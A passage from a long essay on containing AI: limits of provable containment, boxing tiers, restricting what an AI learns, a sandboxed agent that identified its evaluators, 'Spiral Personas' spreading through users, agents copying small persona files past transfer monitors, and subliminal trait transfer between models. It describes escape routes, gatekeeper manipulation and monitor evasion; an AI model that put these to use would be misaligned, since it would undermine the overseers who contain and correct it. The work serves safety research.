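The proof is sound, but it is narrower than the paper's title. It rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't rule out showing that a particular program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues compare the problem to identifying "busy beavers", abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping. No method can identify them at every size, but mathematicians have identified them at the smallest sizes. The work gets rapidly harder as the size increases.

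The proof also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that launching a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying about it. The researchers doubt that people can be as confident about a superintelligence, but that doubt is about how such a machine would behave and doesn't follow from the theorem.

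A real computer has finite memory, so without further input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. Its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, but this is of little practical help in containing a system, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,192 possible states.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed building AI that always stops after a finite number of steps. They argue that developers should guarantee alignment through the architecture from the start, because no one can test an arbitrary model for it. Guaranteed stopping removes the obstacle that the proof relies on. But a program can do harm and then stop, as the harmful routine in the proof does, so keepers would still need a way to check what it does before it finishes.

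Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that, at best, people will have to accept a tiny but nonzero error rate. Haider agrees in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* and recommends managing the risk instead of pursuing perfect containment. But Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where the survival of humanity is at stake. Even a small error rate adds up over many outputs, as it does over many sessions with a gatekeeper, and a hostile AI would look for the outputs that its checker gets wrong.

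### Refusing what nobody can verify

A container can refuse any program it cannot verify, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues define a containable AI as one whose keepers can stop it whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. The theorem depends on the second requirement. Without it, a container that refuses everything is perfectly safe, and a better one could accept a program only when it comes with a proof of harmlessness that a simple checker can confirm. Haider is therefore wrong to conclude from the theorem that no strategy could ever guarantee safety. The theorem shows that a container that guarantees safety must also block some harmless programs.

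In 1973, Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, but he accepted that some might not work when confined. A program that tried to leak information, for example, might get stuck.

However much it is improved, any checker that always finishes and never approves a harmful program must refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it refused only finitely many, its makers could add those to a list of exceptions and would then have the perfect checker that Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible. Whether the refused programs include ones people want can't be determined mathematically.

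Yampolskiy's 2020 paper gives a program that plays tic-tac-toe as an example of a system that people can verify completely from its source code. Engineers have also used formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, in safety-critical work such as scheduling trains. But Alfonseca and colleagues think these methods can't extend to a superintelligence that takes in the state of the world and helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

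They may be right about verifying the AI itself, but its keepers can check what it hands over instead. The keepers could require the AI to prove, for instance, that a program never connects to a network or changes files outside its own folder. As with Clara's device, though, the keepers have no exact definition of a harmless vaccine programme or economic policy. The theorem assumes that harm has such a definition.

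*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* considers the burden on researchers and distinguishes three levels of containment. Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligence, and includes shuffled yes-or-no answers, homomorphic encryption and a data centre in a very inaccessible place. Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as using specialised hardware or preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes, which restrict what a program can access on a computer.

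Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because a team that used it would fall behind. They thought responsible researchers might accept medium containment if it raised their costs by less than an order of magnitude. Light containment was affordable but weak. In the previous two years, critical security flaws had been discovered in every major sandboxing product they examined.

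They also warned that a researcher who runs into a container's limits in the middle of a project may disable something essential to get the work done. A slightly weaker container that people leave switched on could therefore be safer than a stronger one that they work around.

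## Sealing the inputs: limiting what the AI can know

Lampson and most of his successors tried to limit what a program can send out. Keepers can also limit what it takes in. Chalmers, for example, proposed that the AIs in his simulated world must not see how their observers react. People who won the game as the AI often relied on knowledge of the gatekeeper, as Tuxedage did when he tailored a script to SoundLogic. An AI that had never learned anything about humans could not write such a script, and might not even know that there was a gatekeeper.

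Ignorance could also make an AI's work easier to check. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. If it has a good model of what people approve of, it may produce a design that only looks good, much as a student who practises on old exam papers can pass without learning the subject. A design that looks good is more likely to be good if the AI knows about transport but not about the people who will judge its work. Similarly, with Clara's blueprint, an AI would find it harder to hide instructions from her engineers if it didn't know how engineers search. But Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a transit system is for people, and that it is hard to describe the task without telling the AI something about them.

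### How much a few observations can reveal

Restricting an AI's information will not help much if it can work out the rest. Yudkowsky argued in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), that a fast and able mind could work out a great deal. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, forming a binary message that stops after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half later. Scientists find that the bits form a grid and come to suspect that it depicts objects in five-dimensional space. More grids follow at ten-year intervals, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted.

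The senders turn out to be rather dim creatures who are probably running the Earth as a simulation, so humanity is in the position of the AI in the box. Humans work out the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and persuade them to provide internet access. People then trick one sender into mixing proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three of the senders' days from the start of the conversation, which is half a billion years of human time.

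Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He says an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. He agrees that finite data limits what anyone can deduce. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. That limit is generous, since 33 well-chosen bits can single out one person among eight billion.

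The computational physicist titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, replied that a webcam is the wrong instrument. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, which is evidence against the idea that all masses attract. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a windproof enclosure to measure such a force. Extra frames soon stop helping, because frame 2,001 shows almost nothing new. titotal also revealed that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that simulated neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

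titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think relativity fairly likely, which is more than he wrote. They disagree less about containment than about physics. Yudkowsky's own statement of the limit adds that a bit gives no information about anything with which it has no correlation. The humans in his story didn't escape by pure thought, either. The senders showed them pictures of the senders' world, taught them to talk, and finally connected them to the internet. More cautious senders would have worried about what was in the grids as well as how many they sent.

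### What a sealed computation can learn

The researcher known as davidad based a containment scheme on this principle in *Side-channels*, a short post from December 2022. It first concedes that covert channels out of a computer are very hard to eliminate, since someone outside can use a microphone, an accurate clock or a magnetic sensor.

An attacker inside the computation can't use any of these. Suppose the AI is a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Seven times eight is 56 on any machine, so the answer contains no information about which machine computed it. The same is true of longer calculations, including all of the AI's reasoning, which depends only on its code and inputs. The AI might infer that whoever runs it has at least a certain amount of computing power, though davidad isn't sure of even that.

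The scheme therefore requires engineers to make the computation deterministic by removing clocks, network connections and sources of randomness, and by using error-correcting memory. It also requires whoever chooses the training data to leave out facts about the outside world. To test the data, davidad imagines a universe in which atoms follow the physicist Niels Bohr's early, simplified model and the AI's builders are "octopus minds made of organosilicon". The data pass the test if they would be just as likely in that universe as in ours.

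Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, explains why this test works. If *E* is everything the AI has seen, then

P(our world | *E*) / P(octopus world | *E*) = [P(*E* | our world) / P(*E* | octopus world)] × [P(our world) / P(octopus world)].

When *E* is equally likely in both worlds, the fraction in the first square brackets is 1, and the AI ends with the odds it started with. Even a perfect reasoner cannot use *E* to tell which world it is in. But small differences in likelihood compound. If the AI sees a thousand independent puzzles, each 1 percent more likely in our world than in the other, the odds shift toward our world by a factor of about 21,000.

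Games of Go that a program plays against itself come close to passing the test, because they depend on almost nothing but the rules. davidad suggests this is one reason people feel AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, would stay harmless however strong it became. A simulator that moves randomly shaped objects according to Newton's laws would be more useful to engineers, but riskier. Large collections of web pages and YouTube videos fail the test badly.

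Readers of the post questioned whether engineers could meet the first condition. Because computers round off numbers, eight processors that split up a sum may get a slightly different total from one processor that does it all. An AI could learn something about its hardware by checking its arithmetic. davidad answered that aliens might well use many of the same conventions, and that engineers should filter out the ones that vary between manufacturers. One reader still thought that each such detail would reveal a few bits of information. Another raised Spectre, a family of attacks in which a confined program uses precise timing to read memory it shouldn't be able to see. davidad replied that these attacks need some source of nondeterminism, such as a clock, but the reader suspected that a program could improvise a timer from a hardware fault.

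Random errors are a smaller problem. davidad cites a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and estimates that training the language model GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours, which gives at most 0.06 faults in the whole run. A run a thousand times larger might have 60, but a bit flipped by a cosmic ray would give the AI no useful information about human beings.

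Full determinism already exists in blockchains, where many computers must run the same program and get identical results. Making the graphics processors that train AI models deterministic would take more work. davidad thought a laboratory that cared about determinism could achieve it with no noticeable loss of performance, but didn't expect any to do so by default.

Even if all this works, it limits only what the AI can learn. The AI can still influence people through its outputs, and their reactions may then change the AI. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that reviewers who reject a flawed design will probably debug the system that produced it and try again. After many rounds, the reviewers' choices may have produced a system whose designs are good at getting past them, even if its training data contained no facts about people.

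### What an ignorant AI could be used for

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* appeared less than two weeks after *Side-channels* and drew a much bolder conclusion from it. The post argued that a deterministic sandbox with carefully chosen data could hold an AI of any power, with zero probability that the AI would learn anything its keepers hadn't given it. Only random errors would remain, and the post held that nobody can learn from pure noise. It also said the sandbox would carry "no performance penalty", so even selfish developers would use it.

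Most replies addressed that last claim. One commenter compared two teams. Team A's AI understands people and their technology, economy and language, while Team B's AI knows nothing about them. Team A's AI can do many jobs that Team B's can't, so Team B is at a disadvantage even if its sandbox runs at full speed. The ignorance that davidad's other condition requires makes an AI much less useful, even though determinism may have little effect.

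Limiting what an AI knows hinders some tasks more than others. Another commenter noted that an AI can do theoretical mathematics without any facts about the world, but needs a lot of physics, chemistry and mammalian biology to cure cancer. It needs to know how human society works to win a war or an election. Competitors would therefore be tempted to tell their AIs more, since whoever has the fullest and latest data is likely to win.

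The post's defence was to train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, a proposal called STEM AI. But to design a faster computer chip, the AI would have to know in detail how existing chip factories work and which tools are available, and somebody would have to explain what makes a chip good. Very little of this would be the same in the octopus world. When the commenter who had compared the teams made this point, the post's writer conceded that it "might be a big concern" but still thought the approach worth testing.

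Mathematics holds up best against these objections, because a theorem is as true in the octopus world as in ours and a simple program can check its proof. The same commenter doubted that proof software would change the world much, which looks too pessimistic after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Alpöge found that proof with Claude, which had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it doesn't show that an AI trained only on formal mathematics could have done the same.

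Researchers could also use an ignorant AI to test safety methods, since they could watch a method fail and try again without endangering anyone. But an AI that knows nothing about people is a poor test of how a more knowledgeable one would treat them. Such experiments also wouldn't stop another group from building an unboxed AI the following year, and one commenter had seen no plausible plan for using a STEM AI to deal with that.

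### Putting a limit on information

A box may not need to keep the AI completely ignorant. Justin Shovelain proposed limiting the number of bits an AI has about its surroundings, and Elliot McKernon wrote up the idea as "input boxing" in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* (2023). They start from a result in control theory by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. A controller, such as a thermostat, keeps a system in order by measuring it and responding. Each bit of information the controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of disorder than it could without measuring.

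At any moment, the AI's available information is

information at the start + information gathered − information used.

Every action requires some minimum amount of information. If the easiest escape requires more information than the AI has, Shovelain and McKernon count the AI as boxed, however intelligent it is. They assume it already draws every possible conclusion from its data, so their limit is meant to hold even against the ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's story.

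A four-digit door code has 10,000 possible values, so an AI needs about 13.3 bits of information to be sure of the right one. With 10 bits, it can narrow them down to about ten, which gives it one chance in ten on its first try. An AI with too little information to be sure of the code can therefore still escape by guessing. Each missing bit halves its chance of guessing the door code on the first try, but an AI with 10 bits will probably get in if it can try ten codes.

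The researcher John Wentworth gave a counterexample to a related conjecture about the value of information. A short password can unlock a long message, so the value of a few bits can be far out of proportion to their number. Shovelain and McKernon answer that their limit covers the message too, so an input-boxed AI would never read it. That preserves the definition, but keepers would then have to account for everything a password might open, as well as for accidental inputs. Even a cheap camera installed only to show the AI its instructions might pick up the vibration of nearby voices.

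Nobody knows how many bits the easiest escape requires. At roughly one bit per character, a page of English carries about 3,000 bits. A page about the gatekeeper's debts might help the AI more than a library on metallurgy. Shovelain and McKernon also consider withholding only hazardous information, which would leave the AI more useful but give up the guarantee. Another possibility is to delay everything the AI learns by 24 hours, which would weaken it most at tasks that depend on speed, such as trading shares.

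Researchers who study a boxed AI have to open channels to it, and it can learn something about them from their questions. In 2022, participants in a Stanford-linked training programme on AI alignment proposed that researchers open a channel only if its expected scientific value outweighs the risk that the AI would use it to manipulate someone.

An automated test that reports a whole percentage from 0 to 100 gives researchers less than seven bits of information. A person who reads a hundred pages of the AI's output takes in about 300,000 bits. If every bit carries the same small risk, the reading must be roughly 45,000 times as useful as the test to provide the same benefit per unit of risk. The proposal therefore has researchers begin with summary statistics and inspect the AI more closely only if it passes. For a sufficiently capable model, it recommends removing an inspection tool or a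 researcher unless the expected benefit is high, because the AI might manipulate anyone who sees its output.

The participants gave the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, shared confidential information about it and lost his job, although LaMDA was probably not trying to cause any of this. They also proposed a new version of Yudkowsky's game to measure the risk. The gatekeeper would choose which channels to open, score points for correct answers to scientific questions, and lose many points if the AI escaped. A gatekeeper who said no for two hours would score nothing, so the game would test whether a box can be both safe and useful.

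They conceded that raw bits are a crude measure, since people make better decisions when they have time to think about what they read. It is also hard to predict what an experiment will reveal or how well an unfamiliar AI can manipulate people, so the numbers in any such calculation would be guesses.

### Models that learned from human text

*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (Variengien, 2024) suggests letting an AI learn science but no language that people speak today. Developers would translate a large body of scientific writing into Sumerian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia, and train a "scientist" AI only on the translations. A less capable "reporter" AI would translate the scientist's output into English, but only if it concerned medical research. The human operators would see only the reporter's translations.

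Variengien chose Sumerian because it has no known relatives and probably fewer than a thousand fluent experts. If the scientist escaped, it would struggle to talk to people online, and any Sumerian outside the study of ancient texts would look suspicious. To manipulate the operators, the scientist would first have to trick the reporter.

He also mentions Sumerian's substantial body of surviving texts, but it is tiny by the standards of AI training. Prospect's *How AI aids ancient history* puts it at about five million words, while even a modest language model may learn from hundreds of billions. Nearly all of the training text would therefore be modern science translated into Sumerian, with invented words for proteins and clinical trials. That text would still describe patients, doctors and laboratories, so the AI scientist would know a good deal about people and mainly lack a language for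 talking to them. If it escaped, it might learn one by matching Sumerian texts with their published translations.

Today's leading models are very far from meeting any of these conditions. Developers train them on vast amounts of human text, probably including published advice on how to win the AI box game, and the resulting models can already out-argue champion debaters. To make a more ignorant model, developers would have to remove knowledge that appears in almost everything people write.

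Removing even a well-defined kind of knowledge is difficult. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model that they tried to train only on English text from before 1931. They filtered 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, for anachronisms. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency nevertheless got into an early version, and the larger version they released contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes to old books.

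More modern information leaked in after the main training. The researchers used a version of Claude to grade talkie's answers, and an early version of talkie began writing in the numbered lists popular on the modern web. Like the reviewers of the transit system, the grader passed on its preferences without supplying any documents. Filtering text by date is also far easier than filtering out human psychology, which also appears in every novel and newspaper from before 1931.

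An AI can sometimes work out facts it was never given. After seeing a few examples, talkie could write very simple programs in Python, a programming language invented decades after its cutoff. All its correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples, which is far short of deducing physics from an apple. But Levine and colleagues found that such models improve slowly and steadily at the task as they get larger.

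A model that knows a lot about the world may need only a few clues to work out where it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Researchers put the agent in an isolated test environment and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. It identified the institute, inferred an employee's full name, and reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information.

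The agent in this sandbox could explore its own system and reach outside language models through an internal connection, so the sandbox did not test davidad's scheme. The agent found many of its clues in ordinary technical details that the researchers had not thought to hide. It combined these with what it already knew about the institute's work and concluded that it was in a test. Hiding more details might not have prevented this, since AISI warns that a very bare environment can also suggest to an agent that it is being tested. A program that had only ever played Go could not draw that conclusion, because it would have no information about laboratories or tests.

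## Text that spreads between AI models and people

Keepers who limit what a program can send out or take in are trying to contain the program itself. But its behaviour can also get out as text or data while the program stays where it is. Such text or data is a pattern, meaning content that still works when somebody copies it to another medium. A pattern needs a host, which is anything that can run it or act on it, such as a computer, another AI model or a person. Clara's blueprint was a pattern, and her factory was its host. Since 2024, researchers have described several patterns that pass between real AI models, with evidence ranging from repeatable experiments to Reddit posts.

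### Prompts that come back

In the simplest case, a single model repeatedly responds to its own output. In 2024, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues tested whether any text would keep returning in such a loop, in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*. They used three small, downloadable models, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion weights, TinyDolphin with 1.1 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. In the "monologue" setting, a model answered a starting text, then answered its own answer, and so on. The researchers counted a text as self-replicating once at least four identical copies had appeared at regular intervals. They changed the random seed at every step, so a text had to recur despite the randomness in each reply.

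Over 15 runs per model, Qwen reached such a text after a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin after 21. Mistral, by far the largest model, took 191 on average. The texts were dull. TinyDolphin started from a random string of letters and numbers, and within seven steps its output was only thanks to itself and offers to help. Mistral started from the question of whether AI would take over the world. By step 119 it was repeating the same paragraph about ethical collaboration, with "essential" and "vital" changing places.

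The researchers then mixed models and texts in what they called a soup. At each step they picked a random text, gave it to a random model with one or more of the other texts as context, and replaced it with the model's answer. With five texts and the two smaller models, the texts became almost identical, differing by only about two characters because TinyDolphin started everything it wrote with a space and Qwen ended with a line break. In another run, all three models worked on passages from the Declaration of Human Rights in several languages. TinyDolphin always answered in English, so the other languages disappeared, and after more than 900 messages the models were all writing about an error in web-page code.

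The term "self-replicating" overstates what these texts did. None of them led a model to do anything except write it again, and the researchers' loop carried every answer back to a model. The larger model also took much longer to get stuck. But the experiment shows that a text nobody designed to spread can become common just because models tend to reproduce it, and that this can happen across models with different weights.

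### Spiral personas

In 2025, people spread text written by AI personas. A persona is the character that a language model adopts in conversation, and a short text can often bring it back. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a September post by Adele Lopez, describes ChatGPT users who came to believe they had "awakened" a persona and then filled their Reddit accounts with its writings. The writings mentioned spirals, recursion and the AI's awareness of itself so often that Lopez named the characters Spiral Personas.

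The users spread two main kinds of text. A seed is a short prompt designed to make any model that receives it adopt a persona of this type. A spore is a fuller record of one persona, which a user can use to bring it back in a new chat or on another company's model. Many users also posted long manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting the ideas into later models' training data. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that a persona began to direct some such project in about 30 percent of cases. Users also pasted text back and forth between two AIs so that they could converse, and one user joked on Reddit, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

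Lopez found the cases by reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts without help from an AI. This method finds people who post a lot but misses those who met such a persona and just closed the chat, so it can't show how often a persona leads people to spread anything.

Lopez directly observed the posts and their dates. There were almost no such posts before January 2025, then a few, then a surge at the start of April. Lopez also tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and judged that about half of them produced a persona with the right feel. Lopez infers that the personas convinced users to act for them, and that most of these relationships were parasitic because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs. But any convincing would have happened in the private chats where the personas first appeared, and Lopez had only a few transcripts of those.

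One commenter objected that the account left out what the users believed. Somebody who thinks a sentient being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post its messages, and describing Christians as carriers of an infectious text without mentioning their beliefs would explain very little. Lopez replied that the users' good motives don't settle the matter, since a parasite's host might be happy to help it. The commenter is right about the mechanism, because people copy a text of this kind only if it gives them some reason to. But whether they are volunteers or victims doesn't change how far the text spreads.

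A rival explanation involves hardly any transmission. Nearly all the cases trace back to ChatGPT, and probably to a single model, GPT-4o, which may have tended to produce mystical talk for people who enjoyed it. A reader commenting on *Persona Parasitology*, a post from February 2026, argued that a model trained to maximise engagement or upvotes would soon learn to produce "vaguely spiritual nonsense" for receptive users. On this view, the personas resemble one another because the same model wrote them, and the seeds and secret symbols contribute little to their spread.

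Several facts support this. Some users were upset when other people's posts contained insights they had thought were theirs alone. Lopez reads this as a sign of what the AIs want, but it is at least as good a sign that the themes came from a common source rather than from copying. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot conversations, human graders noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told one user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 avoided such claims. New cases largely stopped appearing once GPT-4o was gone. OpenAI first withdrew it on 7 August 2025 and restored it within days after users protested. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the company would retire it on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day.

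The end of the outbreak is weaker evidence than it seems, because a parasite also dies out when its only good host disappears. The two explanations differ on whether the texts work in other models. Lopez's trial on GPT-5 suggests that some do, but Lopez was the only judge and reported no comparison with ordinary mystical prompts. Lopez also thinks that almost any model will produce a Spiral Persona if a user tries to get one, but that GPT-4o was nearly the only model to produce them without being asked. If so, the text can carry the persona from one model to another, but the 2025 outbreak depended on one company's product, and the company was able to end it. It could not have done so if the model's weights had been free to download.

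### Predictions from parasitology

*Persona Parasitology* explores what would follow if the comparison with parasites were correct. It identifies the parasite as an underlying pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and treats the persona as a symptom, like a cough. A persona's good manners are therefore weak evidence that the pattern is harmless. The persona could sincerely ask for peaceful coexistence (if a persona can be sincere) and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting its users.

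In biology, how a parasite spreads affects how much harm it does. A parasite that needs long contact with its host does better if the host stays healthy, while one that only needs the host to leave copies behind can do more damage and still spread. By analogy, *Persona Parasitology* predicts that personas in long private relationships will be fairly mild, and that personas that get people to post widely online will be more harmful. Text aimed at training data could be the most harmful, since its human host only has to upload it once.

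The post makes four predictions. Distinct strains should appear within about a year, each suited to its own route or audience. Features that help copying, such as pleas for continuity and calls for AI rights, should last, while decorative ones, such as spirals and alchemical symbols, should drift. When laboratories suppress the personas, versions that evade suppression should appear within months. Finally, there should be more cases of very mild harm, some of severe harm and fewer in between.

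The first of these is due to be checked now. The post set late 2026 as the time to do so and said that a phenomenon that still looked uniform would count against strong selection. There is little evidence so far. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, an academic paper from August 2026, still describes the spiral as the central image in communities interested in AI sentience. That counts slightly against the prediction that decoration would drift, but the paper cites Lopez's account from the year before, so it is weak as independent evidence. The post had also warned that a small population would pass through too few generations to show much, and the population shrank when GPT-4o was withdrawn.

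The August paper has a clearer example of text that reached AI models through the open internet. In 2024, academics invented an eye condition and described it in two obviously bogus papers on a preprint server. Language models later told people who asked for medical information that the condition was real. The August paper treats this as a case of text passing into later models, though a chatbot could also have found the bogus papers through a web search. Either way, two little-read papers were enough to get a false claim repeated by AI models, which makes the manifestos' stated purpose more plausible than it sounds.

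### Copying a file instead of the weights

Spiral Personas need a person to paste them somewhere. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, argues that an AI agent could copy itself without that help. Its main example is OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the UK AI Security Institute later put in a sandbox. A set of plain text files defines how an OpenClaw agent behaves, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and way of communicating, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. Anyone can download the rest of the software for free, so only these files distinguish one agent from another.

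A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Copying it at 1 megabyte per second takes about 23 days, while a 10-kilobyte persona file takes a hundredth of a second at the same speed. *Personality Self-Replicators* uses less extreme figures, about 50 kilobytes for the files and 1 terabyte for the weights, but the files are still 20 million times smaller. A monitor that watches for unusually large transfers would probably detect the weights but would miss the file. A 10-kilobyte file would even fit into the two-hour chat of Yudkowsky's game.

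The post gives a harmless example. Alice names her agent BobClaw and tells it to make a copy of itself on a hosting service. While she sleeps, it uses her account to create a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its personality files across and starts the second agent. Current models can do all of this. Copying becomes a problem if the agent does it without being told to, or if the copy runs scams and nobody is watching.

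But the file does nothing by itself. The new agent needs access to a capable model as host, usually by paying a company for each request. The file can be small because the host already supplies nearly all of the agent's knowledge and abilities, and the file only selects a character and some aims. A fairer comparison would count the host's weights along with the file, but the weights don't have to be copied because companies already offer models to anyone with an account.

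This dependence gives defenders several ways to intervene. A hosting company can shut down the server, a model provider can refuse the requests, and a payment company can cut off the money. These measures work less well against an agent that runs on a model with downloadable weights, hides its activity, or moves between currencies. The post compares the likely result to computer viruses, which cost a great deal but don't threaten civilisation. In 2021, police in eight countries acted together against a network of malicious software called Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year.

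Selection could make things worse over time. Agents edit their own files as they work. If an edit happens to make copying more likely, agents with that edit will become more common, whether or not any of them aims to spread. The agents that spread most need not be the most capable or the ones their owners like best.

All of this was a forecast. Moltbunker, a project that advertised hosting no authority could switch off, prompted the post, though the post says Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam. It credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, which had already treated copying an agent without its weights as a separate danger. The post rates the harm well below that of a model stealing its own weights, because a model that could do that might be capable of much else.

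### What counts as "the AI"

If an agent's files are on a new server and its model is still in a company's data centre, people will disagree about whether the AI has moved. Writers on AI welfare also have to decide what counts as the AI, because they need to know which thing might deserve moral consideration. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) surveys the candidates, which include the model (the weights), the persona, and the instance (one running conversation). Some philosophers combine these, for example by counting each persona within each instance separately. Anthropic has proposed that the Assistant persona, not the underlying model, is the proper object of moral concern.

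Lopez reached a similar view from the Reddit cases. Once a user had a Spiral Persona, most large models could keep it going, so Lopez concluded that the persona was the agent and the model was only what it ran on. *Persona Parasitology* shifts the focus further from the model, to a pattern behind the persona.

These writers are partly answering different questions. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* holds that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be two separate candidates for moral concern, as identical twins would be. To find out whether a dangerous behaviour has escaped, it is more useful to ask which copied item produces it. If BobClaw runs scams because of a line in its personality file, any capable model that follows the file will run them too. If it can break into computers, that ability is in the weights, and copying the file to a weak model won't transfer it.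 A dangerous agent needs both the aim and the ability, which can come from different places. It therefore makes sense to identify an AI with its weights when tracking skills, but often with its persona when tracking aims.

Developers also train character into the weights, so the division isn't strict. An agent without a personality file still has a default manner and values. Some traits also pass from one model's weights to another's through data that nobody would recognise as describing a character.

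### Traits hidden in numbers

This last effect has the name subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure in four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved some animal, for example cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw away every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
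3. They trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without ever showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

After training, the student models sometimes named the teacher's animal much more often. In one version, a Qwen model was trained on numbers with no visible reference to wolves. It mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and in 50.4 percent after training at the best setting.

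A simplified calculation shows why it matters that teacher and student start from the same model. Let *d* be the small change to the original weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* describe how the model's output on some input responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about *Jd*. A student that starts from the same weights, and takes one small training step to close this gap, changes its weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is proportional to

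*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's altered weights, or at worst neither towards nor away from them, whatever the input is about. A student built on a different model has a different *J*, so the overlap can be positive or negative. The calculation covers only one small step with idealised outputs, so it shows that a trait can pass from teacher to student this way, but not how strongly.

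Experiments support the need for a shared starting point, at least for numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to pass a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and another model, OLMo, failed in both directions. A Qwen student named dogs 10.1 percent of the time before training on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo teacher, and 5.2 percent afterward. In the other direction, the figure rose from 11.9 to 13.2 percent.

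A trait can last through many generations of models if each starts from the same original model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to prefer owls, trained a student on numbers the teacher wrote, then had each student write numbers to train the next, for ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, so the preference could reach it only through the numbers. When asked about animals, the starting teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. After the first generation, each kept on average about nine-tenths of the previous one's rate. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of their three starting teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster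 in a typical chain.

Models can also pass on traits through data other than numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, and a second model checked that the meaning had not changed. Students trained on the paraphrases became up to 19.1 percentage points more likely to express the teacher's preference. The effect was about as large when the sentences contradicted that preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between modalities (kinds of data such as text or images). In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote its own texts, and a judge model with the trait scored them. The student picked up the trait from the scores without ever seeing the teacher's writing. Claude's grading of talkie had passed on a style of writing in much the same way.

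Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues produced it only with LoRA, a training method that saves computation by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. The effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers did so in only 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the standard introductory instruction it had seen in training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there.

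However, a model may still have a trait that doesn't show in its answers. Without that standard instruction, the tenth-generation student models in Vo and colleagues' experiment never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-loving teachers. Adding the same shift to the original model made it start mentioning owls.

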